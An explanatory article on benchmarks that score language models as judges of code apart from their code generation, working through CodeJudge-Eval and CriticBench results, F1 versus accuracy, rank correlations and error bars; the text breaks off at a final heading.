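# Benchmarks that measure how well language models judge code, apart from how well they write it

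## What it means to score judging apart from writing

Code judging is the task of deciding whether a given program is correct, or which of two programs is. People usually rank language models on a different task, writing a program from a description. The usual measure of writing is the generation score, the share of programming problems for which a model's own code passes the tests (called pass@1 when the model gets one attempt). A smaller group of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, measures judging. The research is young. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models as judges of software, found 42 studies up to August 2025, of which only one dated from 2023 and 27 dealt with generated code.

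A short problem makes the difference concrete. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) use it as a worked example in the instructions they give to judges. Someone climbs a staircase of N stairs, taking one or two at a time. The program must print the number of ways to do this, and the order of the moves does not matter. For N = 3 the answer is 2: three single steps, or one single and one double. Suppose that somebody hands in the following invented candidate (a candidate is a program that a judge has to assess):

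```python
def count_ways(n):
    return (n + 1) // 2
```

The double slash means division rounded down. The program is short, looks reasonable and returns 2 for N = 3, as the example in the problem requires. But it returns 1 for N = 2, although there are two ways up. It is right only when N is odd. The correct formula is `n // 2 + 1`.

| | Writing | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives | the problem | the problem and the candidate |
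| The model returns | a program | a verdict, "correct" or "wrong" |
| A right answer | any program that passes the tests | "wrong" |
| Chance of success by guessing | close to nil | one in two |

A model writing code can choose any method that works, while a model judging code has to follow someone else's method and find an input that breaks it, or solve the problem itself and compare the two solutions.

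Judging needs its own score because some people rely on a model to check code that they cannot check themselves, and its skill at writing code helps them only as far as it carries over to judging. Tests can also check code, but He and colleagues point out that good test suites and working execution environments take a lot of human effort. Researchers already pick judges by their judging scores. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade completions, partly because Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured its accuracy at 74.66% in *CodeJudgeBench*. That test had the model choose between a right and a wrong answer, whereas *DevBench* has it grade one completion at a time for relevance and helpfulness. A separate check against 450 completions scored by people found large disagreements in 50 cases.

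### How tests produce the labels

Researchers score a judge against a ground-truth label, which usually comes from running the candidate program. Zhao and colleagues ran every candidate on each of its problem's tests and recorded one of five outcomes per test: a syntax error found before the program starts, a crash, a run of more than two seconds, a wrong output, or acceptance. They labeled a candidate "correct" only if it was accepted on every test. Jiang and colleagues likewise count a program as bad if it fails a single test. The judge sees none of these results and has to decide by reading alone, which is called execution-free judging.

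Test-based labels err mostly by marking faulty programs as correct. A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but one that passes every test may still fail on other inputs. If the staircase problem had come with tests for only N = 3, 7 and 15, the faulty candidate would have been labeled correct, and a judge that spotted the fault would have lost a point. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping only introductory problems with more than 20 tests, interview problems with more than 80, and competition problems with more than 40. This left 457 of 5,000 problems.

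Some mislabelling probably remains in any set built this way, and it limits the score a perfect judge can get. If 100 of 200 candidates are labelled correct, but six of those 100 contain a fault that the tests missed, a perfect judge scores 97%. In a benchmark of pairs, the same mistake means that both programs are wrong, so the question has no right answer.

### The formats

He et al. describe a judge as a function that takes the criteria, one or more items to assess and sometimes a reference, such as a solution known to be correct. It returns a result and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Assessment is pointwise when the judge sees one candidate at a time, pairwise when it compares two, and listwise when it ranks more than two. Within this scheme, five formats matter for judging whether code is correct.

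In the simplest test of judging, a model gives one verdict on one program. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions this way. GPT-4-turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, was the best of the eight but still frequently misjudged code.

A finer version of the task asks the judge to choose among several error classes. CodeJudge-Eval, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has nine options in its hardest setting: correct, fails to compile, and seven combinations of wrong output, crash and timeout. Easier settings merge these into six or three options. For the staircase candidate, the correct answer would be "wrong output only". A judge that answered "wrong output and timeout" would score nothing despite recognising that the program was faulty, so results with nine classes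 are not directly comparable to results with two.

In the pairwise format, the judge sees one correct and one incorrect program and picks the better one. Jiang and colleagues allow no ties, show every pair in both orders and average the two results. Guessing therefore scores 50%, and so does always picking the program shown first. Averaging keeps position bias, a change of verdict caused only by the order of the candidates, from raising a judge's score, though it does not remove the bias. The format also gives the judge a guarantee that exactly one of the two programs works, which a user seldom has in practice.

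Jiang and colleagues took their pairwise prompt from JudgeBench, an earlier benchmark of the same format. The prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the candidates with it. This is sensible, but it makes the judging score depend partly on how well the model writes code, because a model that cannot solve the problem may compare both candidates with a wrong answer.

Other judges return a scalar score. A general-purpose model may give a mark from one to five. Developers train reward models to score responses, and use the scores to train other models or select among their outputs. A reward model often has an extra layer that produces the number directly. The code subsets of reward-model benchmarks count how often the correct program gets the higher score. Coarse marks can easily produce ties. When Jiang and colleagues had ten open models mark programs from one to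 five, between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied. Qwen3-14B marked the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs and the incorrect one higher in 7.6%, and tied on the rest. Its accuracy is 45.5% if ties count as errors and 68.9% if they count as half a point.

The last format is the critique, a verdict with an explanation of what is wrong. Tests can check the verdict but not the explanation. A critic might correctly reject the staircase candidate but give a false reason, such as that it counts "one, then two" and "two, then one" as different ways. A programmer who acted on that explanation would try to fix a fault that does not exist.

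### Accuracy, F1 and trivial strategies

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, since many benchmarks contain far more wrong programs than correct ones. The remedy is to score each class separately. For the class "wrong", precision is the share of programs the judge called wrong that really are wrong, and recall is the share of the wrong programs that the judge caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

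F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 values of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

In an invented set of 100 programs, 90 are wrong and 10 are correct. A trivial strategy, a rule that ignores the code, answers "wrong" every time. A real judge reads the code, rejects 76 of the 90 wrong programs and accepts 8 of the 10 correct ones.

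| | Accuracy | F1, "wrong" | F1, "correct" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "wrong" | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Real judge | 84% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The trivial strategy has the higher accuracy, even though it would reject every working program. Macro F1 correctly ranks it below the other.

In the three-option setting of Zhao and colleagues, 1,510 of the 1,860 candidates belong to the class "compiles but has errors". Choosing that option every time yields an accuracy of 81.18%, but a macro F1 of only 29.87 out of 100, because F1 is 0.896 for that class and zero for the other two. An accuracy of 80% on such a set is no evidence that a model can judge code. In a balanced set of pairs, the baseline is 50%, and plain accuracy is sufficient.

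Macro F1 can be unstable when a class is small. In the invented set, the F1 for "correct" is based on only ten programs, so changing one verdict in that class noticeably changes the whole score.

### Two questions about writing and judging

Jiang and colleagues remark that strong code generation does not necessarily translate into strong judging. This raises the ranking question, which is whether models rank in the same order by judging as by writing. Zhao and colleagues observe that a model able to write correct code for a problem may still misjudge other code for the same problem. This raises the same-problem question, which is whether a model that can solve a problem also correctly judges other people's code for it. Readers easily mistake evidence on one question for evidence on the other.

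An example with three hypothetical models shows that the answers can differ. Each model writes a solution to each of 100 problems and judges one candidate solution per problem.

| Model | Problems solved | Judged correctly, among solved | Judged correctly, among unsolved | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% |
| B | 60 | 39 of 60 (65%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 65% |
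| C | 40 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 60% |

The models rank in the same order on judging as on generation, so anyone choosing a judge from this table could safely go by the generation score. But no model judges code more accurately for the problems it can solve than for those it can't, and model A misjudges the candidate for 24 of the 80 problems it solved.

A model that writes better code can also be the worse judge, even when both models judge more accurately on problems they can solve. Suppose model D solves 80 of 100 problems and judges 75% of candidates correctly on those and 55% on the rest, while model E solves 60 and judges 90% and 60% correctly. If every problem has the same number of candidates, D's overall judging accuracy is 71% and E's is 78%.

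To test whether being able to solve a problem helps a model judge code for it, a benchmark must report judging accuracy separately for the problems the model can solve and those it can't. A model that judges 70% of candidates correctly on problems it can solve might do just as well on the others. Even a clear gap between the two would not prove that solving helps, because the problems a model can solve tend to be easier, and code for easier problems may be easier to judge.

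### Measuring agreement between two rankings

For the ranking question the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. Without ties, the formula for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five more invented models:

| Model | Generation score | Rank | Judging accuracy | Rank | d² |
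|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 82% | 1 | 71% | 2 | 1 |
| W | 74% | 2 | 76% | 1 | 1 |
| X | 69% | 3 | 62% | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 55% | 4 | 66% | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 41% | 5 | 53% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. (If models tie, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and one computes the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks.)

With only five models, a ρ of 0.8 or more can arise by chance. Eight of the 120 possible orders reach it, so a random judging ranking would do so about once in 15 attempts. The value also depends on which models are included. Without Z, which comes last in both rankings, the other four give ρ = 0.6. A study that includes a few very weak models will therefore tend to report better agreement than one limited to the leaders, even if the leaders' rankings are the same in both. The size of the gaps between scores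 doesn't affect ρ, so V and W would count as swapped whether they were five points or a tenth of a point apart.

### How precise an accuracy is

Whether five points mean anything depends on the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imagined stock. An accuracy p measured on n independent items then has the standard error

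SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a judge with an accuracy of 75%:

| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.1 | ±12.0 |
| 100 | 4.3 | ±8.5 |
| 164 | 3.4 | ±6.6 |
| 500 | 1.9 | ±3.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | ±1.9 |

Several code subsets of larger benchmarks are small enough to belong in the upper rows. The formula is, if anything, too optimistic for these subsets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies and found that at 100 items the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails for a judge that gets 20 out of 20 right, because it gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to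 100%. They also suggest Bayesian methods for macro F1, where the formula does not apply because macro F1 is not an average over independent items.

When two judges are scored on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If V and W had each judged 100 items, it would be 6.2 points, larger than the five-point gap between them. Miller recommends comparing models item by item when both have judged the same set, because the same items are usually hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to 4.4 points, which is still too large to tell which is ahead. If the true order of V and W were reversed, ρ would be 0.9 instead of 0.8.

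All this assumes that items are independent, which they often aren't in code-judging sets. Showing a pair in both orders produces two verdicts on one item, so n is the number of pairs. Several candidates for one problem aren't independent either, because a judge that misreads the problem may get all of them wrong. The standard correction divides the number of items by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per source, such as a problem, and r is the correlation between results for items from the same source. The result is the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

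How much this matters depends on r, which varies widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) put r at about 0.74 for variants of one maths template and about 0.03 for programming tasks from one code repository. Zhao and colleagues' set has 1,860 candidates for 457 problems, or about four per problem. If r were 0.03, those candidates would be equivalent to roughly 1,680 independent ones, and if it were 0.74, to fewer than 600.

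## CodeJudge-Eval: naming the verdict on a program

The simplest tests of code judging allow only two verdicts. CodeJudge-Eval also requires the judge to name how a faulty program fails. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark to argue that judging code is a different ability from writing it. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. Their argument is still worth examining, as is a probable flaw in the scoring that affects the comparison between the two leading models.

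### From 5,000 problems to 1,860 programs

The problems come from the test set of APPS, a 2021 collection of programming exercises with three difficulty levels. Zhao and colleagues took programs that 16 language models had written for its 5,000 problems. They then dropped the problems with few tests, which left 457 (133 introductory, 178 interview and 146 competition).

The 16 programs for each problem made 7,312 in total, many of which failed in the same way. For each problem, the researchers kept one randomly chosen program per verdict, which left 1,860. A judge therefore sees the same problem several times with programs that deserve different verdicts, and cannot do well just by recognising the problem. Under the finest labels, no verdict occurs twice for one problem, so a rule based only on the problem can be right on at most one program for each of the 457 problems, or 24.6% of the programs.

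The selection also affects the mix of verdicts, and only 178 of the 1,860 programs are correct. Each problem contributes at most one correct program, so 279 problems have none, and all 16 models had failed on those. A judge can therefore often infer that a program is wrong just from the difficulty of the problem.

### How a list of test results becomes a label

The label records which kinds of failure occurred across a program's tests. It ignores how often they occurred and in what order.

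Take the staircase problem again, where the order of the moves does not matter and the right answer is `n // 2 + 1`. Here is another invented candidate:

```python
def count_ways(n):
    if n < 2:
        return 1
    return count_ways(n - 1) + count_ways(n - 2)
```

This program wrongly counts different orders as different ways, and its running time grows explosively with n. Four tests might give the following results:

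| Test | Right answer | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 1 | 1 | accepted |
| N = 2 | 2 | 2 | accepted |
| N = 4 | 3 | 5 | wrong output |
| N = 50 | 26 | nothing within two seconds | timeout |

The two acceptances drop out and the label is "wrong output and timeout". The three settings of the benchmark differ in how finely they divide such labels:

| What happened on the tests | Hard setting | Easy setting |
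|---|---|---|
| Every test accepted | correct | correct |
| Program did not compile | compilation error | compilation error |
| Wrong outputs | wrong output only | compiles but has errors |
| Crashes | crash only | compiles but has errors |
| Timeouts | timeout only | compiles but has errors |
| Wrong outputs and crashes | wrong output and crash | compiles but has errors |
| Wrong outputs and timeouts | wrong output and timeout | compiles but has errors |
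| Crashes and timeouts | crash and timeout | compiles but has errors |
| All three | all three | compiles but has errors |

The middle setting merges the nine labels into six, the largest of which covers 583 programs. All three settings use the same 1,860 programs.

The finer labels depend on the choice of tests as well as on the program. Without the test for N = 50, the staircase candidate would be labeled "wrong output only". With an additional test for N = 5,000, Python would stop the program for nesting too many calls, and the label would become "all three". The judge is not given the tests, so even if it correctly identifies the program as wrong and slow, it cannot determine whether any test contains a number large enough to reveal the slowness. Some of its errors in the hard setting therefore result from not having the tests, even though it analyzed the program correctly. The easy setting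 mostly avoids this problem, so it better measures whether a model can tell correct code from faulty code.

### The scores of 2024

The main experiment tested 12 models. Each received the problem, the program and the list of options, without any worked example. The table shows accuracy and macro F1, both out of 100, for six of the models and for three rules that ignore the code. Macro F1 is averaged over the classes, so trivial strategies score poorly on it.

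| | Accuracy: easy | Accuracy: middle | Accuracy: hard | F1: easy | F1: middle | F1: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.76 | 16.29 | 12.31 | 25.65 | 15.08 | 10.75 |
| Always "correct" | 9.57 | 9.57 | 9.96 | 5.82 | 2.91 | 2.26 |
| Always the most frequent label | 81.18 | 31.34 | 25.52 | 29.87 | 7.95 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 84.30 | 31.56 | 30.75 | 38.16 | 20.67 | 13.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.11 | 31.18 | 30.86 | 50.83 | 27.02 | 19.05 |
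| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.38 | 31.29 | 28.39 | 33.91 | 22.65 | 15.76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.06 | 16.24 | 12.63 | 18.68 | 10.31 | 5.83 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 59.84 | 5.16 | 5.48 | 21.15 | 3.78 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.38 | 9.73 | 9.68 | 7.28 | 2.80 | 1.97 |

On the easy setting, GPT-4o has the highest accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest macro F1, the metric Zhao and colleagues recommend. Accuracy is not very informative here, because always choosing the most frequent label scores about as well. GPT-4o judged 58 more of the 1,860 programs correctly than that rule would, and Claude judged 20 fewer. On the middle setting, the three best models all came within half a point of the rule's accuracy.

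In the hard setting they did somewhat better. Their accuracies of 28% to 31% exceed the 24.6% that a judge could reach by looking only at the problem, so they must have got something out of the code. (The 25.52% in the table for the most frequent label is itself above that ceiling. The hard-setting scores of the three rules fit a set of 1,787 programs and eight labels, so they are probably slightly off.)

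All eight open models in the main experiment scored below random choice on macro F1 in the easy setting. This does not mean that they are worse than chance at judging code. Random guessing gets some answers right in every class, while a model that gives nearly the same answer every time scores close to zero on the other classes. Scores in this range mostly reflect which answer a model defaults to.

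### A probable error in GPT-4o's macro F1

GPT-4o's accuracy and average F1 on the easy setting are inconsistent. An accuracy of 84.30% means 1,568 right verdicts. Only 1,510 programs belong to the class "compiles but has errors", so at least 58 of the right verdicts were in the two small classes. The F1 for the large class must therefore be at least 89, and the F1 values of the two small classes must add up to at least 28. The average of the three is then at least 39, but the published value is 38.16.

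The most likely explanation is that the scoring program could not read some answers. Zhao and colleagues used search patterns to extract each model's choice and recorded a failure to answer when the patterns found nothing. Common statistics software treats such failures as a fourth class, whose F1 is always zero, and therefore divides the sum of the F1 scores by four instead of three. A single unreadable answer among 1,860 is enough to cut the score by a quarter.

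The scores of another model, Mistral-Nemo, support this explanation. Its accuracy is about 9.5% in every setting, which is what a judge would get by almost always answering "correct". That strategy would yield a macro F1 of 5.8, 2.9 and 1.9 with three, six and nine classes, or 4.4, 2.5 and 1.7 with one more class in each setting. Mistral-Nemo's published scores are 4.55, 2.52 and 1.76, close to the second set.

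If the same thing happened to GPT-4o, its macro F1 over the three real classes was 50.9, about level with Claude's 50.83, and a few badly formatted answers, or even one, would explain the change of leader in the easy setting. But Claude's score may contain the same error, in which case its true value was 67.8 and its lead was larger than it appeared. It is impossible to tell from the published numbers which is the case. Claude's lead is more certain in the finer settings, where one more class makes less difference. Even if only GPT-4o's scores there are corrected upwards, Claude leads by about three points in the middle setting and four in the hard one.

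### Size and prompting

Larger models in the same family judged code better. In the easy setting, Qwen2's macro F1 rose from 8.50 at 1.5 billion parameters to 14.51 at 7 billion and 35.30 at 72 billion, not far below GPT-4o's published score. Llama 3.1's rose from 11.81 at 8 billion to 27.96 at 70 billion, but only to 28.56 at 405 billion. Larger models in a family usually also write better code, so this result suggests that judging and writing code have a good deal in common. However, the lower scores are all below random choice, and part of the rise may mean only that larger models stop giving the same answer to everything.

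The researchers also put worked examples into the prompt, each showing a program with its verdict. These changed the easy-setting scores so much that they changed the ranking as well:

| Worked examples | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.16 | 50.83 | 18.68 |
| One | 52.52 | 55.68 | 35.62 |
| Two | 26.56 | 45.62 | 38.65 |
| Three | 28.61 | 43.68 | 32.00 |

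Adding one example to the prompt raised GPT-4o by 14.36 points and Claude by 4.85, which shrank the gap between them from 12.67 points to 3.16. With two examples, GPT-3.5 moved 12 points ahead of GPT-4o, though it is implausible that GPT-3.5 understands code better. A ranking that depends this much on the prompt partly measures how well the prompt suits each model.

An example also shows the model how to format its answer. If the single example eliminated GPT-4o's unreadable answers, the change in the number of classes would account for 12.7 of the 14.36 points, and the model's judging would have improved by less than two points. The same change could explain at most 6.2 of the 16.94 points GPT-3.5 gained, so the example probably helped that model in other ways too.

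Zhao and colleagues suggest that scores fell with further examples because longer prompts impair a model's reasoning. Prompt length may be part of the cause, but it does not by itself explain why the second example halved GPT-4o's score while GPT-3.5's rose by three points.

A last experiment replaced the single plain example with one that included the reasoning behind the verdict, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Compared with the plain example, it changed macro F1 as follows:

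| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −12.55 | +5.30 | +6.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −10.64 | +5.03 | +7.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +3.59 | +0.94 | +4.58 |

The gains in the two finer settings make sense, because a judge that has to name the kind of failure needs to trace what the program does. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses in the easy setting to the task, saying that deciding only whether a program is correct does not need detailed analysis. This is unconvincing, since finding a subtle fault takes analysis whatever the options are. GPT-4o lost 24% of its score and Claude 19%, roughly the drop that an additional class of unreadable answers would cause. Longer answers give a search pattern more chances to fail, so formatting may explain these losses as well.

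### Is judging a separate skill?

Zhao and colleagues draw on three findings to argue that judging and writing differ.

DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model that specialises in code, had done about as well as GPT-3.5 on HumanEval and MBPP, two generation benchmarks of short Python problems. As a judge it scored far lower, with a macro F1 of 7.28 against 18.68. This bears on whether models rank in the same order at writing and judging code, but both scores are below the 25.65 of random choice. DeepSeek-Coder gave 193 right verdicts, only 15 more than it would have by always answering "correct", so it seems to have approved nearly every program. If GPT-3.5's macro F1 was also averaged over an additional class, its true value was 24.9, about the same as random choice. The comparison is therefore between a model that almost always gave one answer and a model that varied its answers without much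 success.

The claim doesn't fit code models as a group well either. CodeLlama, another small code model, scored higher than GPT-3.5 in the easy setting but lower in the other two.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* independently tested the same two models, among others, as judges of Java code. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored between 0.00 and 0.03, depending on which of four prompts it received. GPT-3.5 scored between 0.07 and 0.16, and no model exceeded 0.21. GPT-3.5 came out ahead again, so its advantage over DeepSeek-Coder may be real, but both models judged poorly, and the difference between them is weak evidence of how capable judges would rank.

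A further argument is that problems which are easier to solve were not easier to judge. The macro F1 scores by level of difficulty were:

| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.9 | 35.8 | 47.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.0 | 47.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.8 | 23.3 | 21.8 |

GPT-4o's jump at competition level may come from the scoring. If the model gave unreadable answers at the two lower levels and none at the highest, its corrected scores would be 51.9, 47.7 and 47.5, a slight decline as the problems get harder. Claude's scores show no clear trend with difficulty, and GPT-3.5 scores below random choice at every level.

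The levels would be hard to compare even without this problem. The 178 correct programs average about 60 per level, so a few verdicts can noticeably change the score. The mix of verdicts probably also differs between levels, and macro F1 depends on that mix. Some levels may also have programs that are harder to judge, because a model's failed attempt at an easy problem may contain a subtle fault, while its attempt at a competition problem may be obviously wrong. Even if difficulty did affect the two tasks differently, the same models could still lead on both.

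The argument that speaks most directly to the same-problem question, whether a model that can solve a problem also judges other code for it correctly, uses only problems that the model had solved. Zhao and colleagues counted how often the model then judged other models' solutions correctly:

| | Correct generations | Correct judgements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 120 | 31 | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 107 | 36 | 34% |
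| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 119 | 7 | 6% |

The size of this apparently enormous gap depends on what counts as a correct judgement. At about four programs per problem, GPT-4o would have given some 490 verdicts on the problems it had solved. If only 31 of those had been right, it would have done far worse than random choice in any of the three settings, so the 31 is more likely a number of problems than of verdicts.

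Perhaps a problem counted only if the model judged all of its programs correctly, which is much stricter than requiring it to write one working solution. A judge that is right about each program 71% of the time, independently of the others, will be right about all four on only about a quarter of the problems. If so, GPT-4o could score 26% and still be a fairly decent judge.

Or the model may have judged one program per problem and chosen among the nine labels of the hard setting. In that case, the figures of 26%, 34% and 6% should be compared with the three models' accuracies of 31%, 31% and 13% on the whole hard set. Being able to solve a problem would then have given no consistent advantage in judging code for it. This would be the more interesting result, but many of the verdicts counted as errors would be ones where the model correctly recognised that a program was faulty and chose the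 wrong label for the fault.

On either reading, a model can solve a problem and still misjudge other code for it. The comparison does not show how much solving a problem helps with judging, because it has no figures for the problems that the models failed to solve. The generation counts are also a little surprising, since GPT-3.5 solved more problems than Claude and only one fewer than GPT-4o. If all three models attempted all 457 problems, chance could easily produce differences of this size, so the counts cannot be used to rank the models at writing code.

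### No results for newer models

No one appears to have published CodeJudge-Eval results for models from 2025 or 2026. The project's page, CodeLLM-Research's *CodeJudge-Eval*, has the original results but no leaderboard. Open Code LLM Research Community, which hosts the data, last updated it on 21 August 2024.

The scores almost certainly understate what models can do today, because the CodeJudge-Eval results include no thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that thinking models clearly outperformed the rest in their pairwise test.

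A new run could include models trained on all 1,860 programs and their labels, which have been public for more than two years. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Using several programs per problem makes it harder for a model to succeed from memory, but does not stop a developer from training on the full set. A new run would also be more useful if it reported unreadable answers separately from wrong verdicts.

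## CriticBench: the same models writing, critiquing and correcting code

Zhao and colleagues measured judging in detail but had only rough figures for writing. Comparing the two abilities requires a benchmark that scores the same models on both. CriticBench, which a group at Tsinghua University published in 2024, does this by having 15 models write code, critique code and correct it. Google researchers published a different benchmark with the same name in 2023, but it measures only critique. Both are dated, since they tested models from 2024 or earlier and none of those is a thinking model.

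### Google's benchmark: wrong programs that almost work

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, wanted wrong answers that look right. For the code part, they took HumanEval's 164 Python problems, had four versions of Google's PaLM-2 model write 100 programs for each, and ran the programs on each problem's tests. From each model's attempts at a problem, they kept one program that passed every test and one that failed, choosing the latter from the failing programs that had passed the most tests. They also dropped the problems that a model solved more often than not. This left 541 correct and 541 wrong programs, so guessing scores 50%.

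The largest PaLM-2 model judged 54.14% of the 1,082 programs correctly, and no model did well. If the programs are independent, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the model was probably slightly better than guessing. Luo and colleagues add that even expert engineers often find it hard to judge code without running it.

Part of the difficulty comes from the prompt, which instructs judges to reject programs that take far too long to run. One of its three worked examples is a recursive function that counts paths through a grid, marked incorrect only because it is slow. But the labels come from unit tests, which a slow program can pass if the inputs are small, so a judge may have lost points for following the instructions.

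At least one label also looks wrong. The problem is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The candidate checks whether their distance is less than or equal to the threshold, so for the numbers 1 and 2 and a threshold of 1 it wrongly returns true. The tests didn't catch this error, and the candidate is labeled "correct".

Luo and colleagues also had PaLM-2 models of different sizes judge their own answers. Larger models did this better on maths problems, but models of every size struggled on code, so the results don't show whether a model judges its own code worse than other code. Models also judged answers more accurately on questions where they gave the same answer more often, which the researchers used as a measure of certainty. That measure doesn't work for programs, so this finding doesn't extend to code.

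### The Tsinghua benchmark: three tasks per problem

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,825 questions from five domains, including code. The code part has 464 Python problems, 300 from MBPP and all 164 from HumanEval. Each comes with one candidate solution by one of eight models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and six from the LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families). The researchers sampled candidates at random rather than selecting deceptive ones, so many of the faults are probably easier to spot than those in Google's set.

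For the staircase problem, a model under test first writes its own solution. It then reads the faulty candidate, `(n + 1) // 2`, and writes a critique, which should end in the verdict "wrong". Finally, it gets the candidate and its own critique and tries to write a working program, such as one that returns `n // 2 + 1`.

The score for writing and correction is the percentage of programs that work. The score for critique is the F1 for the class "wrong", on a scale of 0 to 100, and depends only on the verdict. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people grade critiques from this benchmark, and 26.0% were poor despite having the right verdict. That is almost a third of the critiques with the right verdict.

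The table shows the code results, with each model's ranks and the squared difference between them:

| | Writing | Rank | Critique F1 | Rank | d² | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.57 | 1 | 91.36 | 1 | 0 | 76.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.32 | 2 | 73.13 | 2 | 0 | 61.85 |
| Mixtral 8×7B Instruct | 51.08 | 3 | 67.38 | 3 | 0 | 49.57 |
| Phi-2 | 50.22 | 4 | 12.14 | 14 | 100 | 35.34 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 48.71 | 5 | 62.39 | 5 | 0 | 42.89 |
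| LLaMA-2 70B | 39.66 | 6 | 53.72 | 9 | 9 | 39.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.58 | 7 | 49.27 | 10 | 9 | 38.15 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 37.07 | 8 | 57.79 | 6 | 4 | 37.28 |
| Vicuna 33B | 27.16 | 9 | 65.23 | 4 | 25 | 21.98 |
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 25.86 | 10 | 54.77 | 7 | 9 | 29.74 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 25.00 | 11 | 19.82 | 13 | 4 | 38.36 |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.84 | 12 | 39.59 | 11 | 1 | 19.61 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 20.69 | 13.5 | 54.43 | 8 | 30.25 | 30.82 |
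| Vicuna 7B | 20.69 | 13.5 | 29.83 | 12 | 2.25 | 32.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 18.75 | 15 | 7.74 | 15 | 0 | 37.93 |

(The published code table gives three different rows the name LLaMA-2 70B Chat. The order of the rows in the main results table suggests that the first two are the 7B and 13B versions.)

### How far the two rankings agree

The squared differences add up to 193.5, so Spearman's rank correlation is

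ρ = 1 − 6 × 193.5 / (15 × 224) = 0.65

Correcting for the one tie does not change ρ to two decimal places. Fewer than one in a hundred random orderings would agree this well, so models that write better code tend to get higher critique scores. The strength of this tendency is unclear, because a rough 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.2 to 0.9. Even that range assumes the 15 models are independent, although most belong to a few families.

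Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, accounts for more than half of the total. It ranks fourth at writing and fourteenth at critique. Without it, the other 14 models move up, the squared differences add up to 83.5, and

ρ = 1 − 6 × 83.5 / (14 × 195) = 0.82

Lin and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 critiques poorly because of its training, which concentrated on textbook-style material and exercises for reasoning, language and knowledge. But its score mainly shows that it rarely rejected a faulty program. An F1 of 12.14 means that it caught at most 30 of the 292 wrong programs in the set. It may have been unable to detect the faults, or it may have tended to answer "correct" regardless of the program.

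The way a model was trained also matters elsewhere in the table. Five of the models are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. These five rank in exactly the same order at writing and at critique. Differences appear when the tuned models are included, as the LLaMA-2 family shows:

| LLaMA-2 | Writing: base | Writing: chat | Critique F1: base | Critique F1: chat |
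|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 18.75 | 20.69 | 7.74 | 54.43 |
| 13B | 25.00 | 25.86 | 19.82 | 54.77 |
| 70B | 39.66 | 37.07 | 53.72 | 57.79 |

Chat training hardly changed how well these models wrote code, but it multiplied the smallest model's critique score by seven. The chat models were probably just more willing to call code wrong, rather than having learned judging as a separate skill. Coin tosses would have scored slightly higher than the 7B and 13B chat models did.

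We also can't learn much about thinking models from a ranking of these 15 models. Tang and colleagues found that o1-mini, an early thinking model, was much better at critique than conventional models, although their generation scores were comparable. They tested maths and multiple-choice questions and scored each critique by whether the model's corrected answer was right.

### What always answering "wrong" would score

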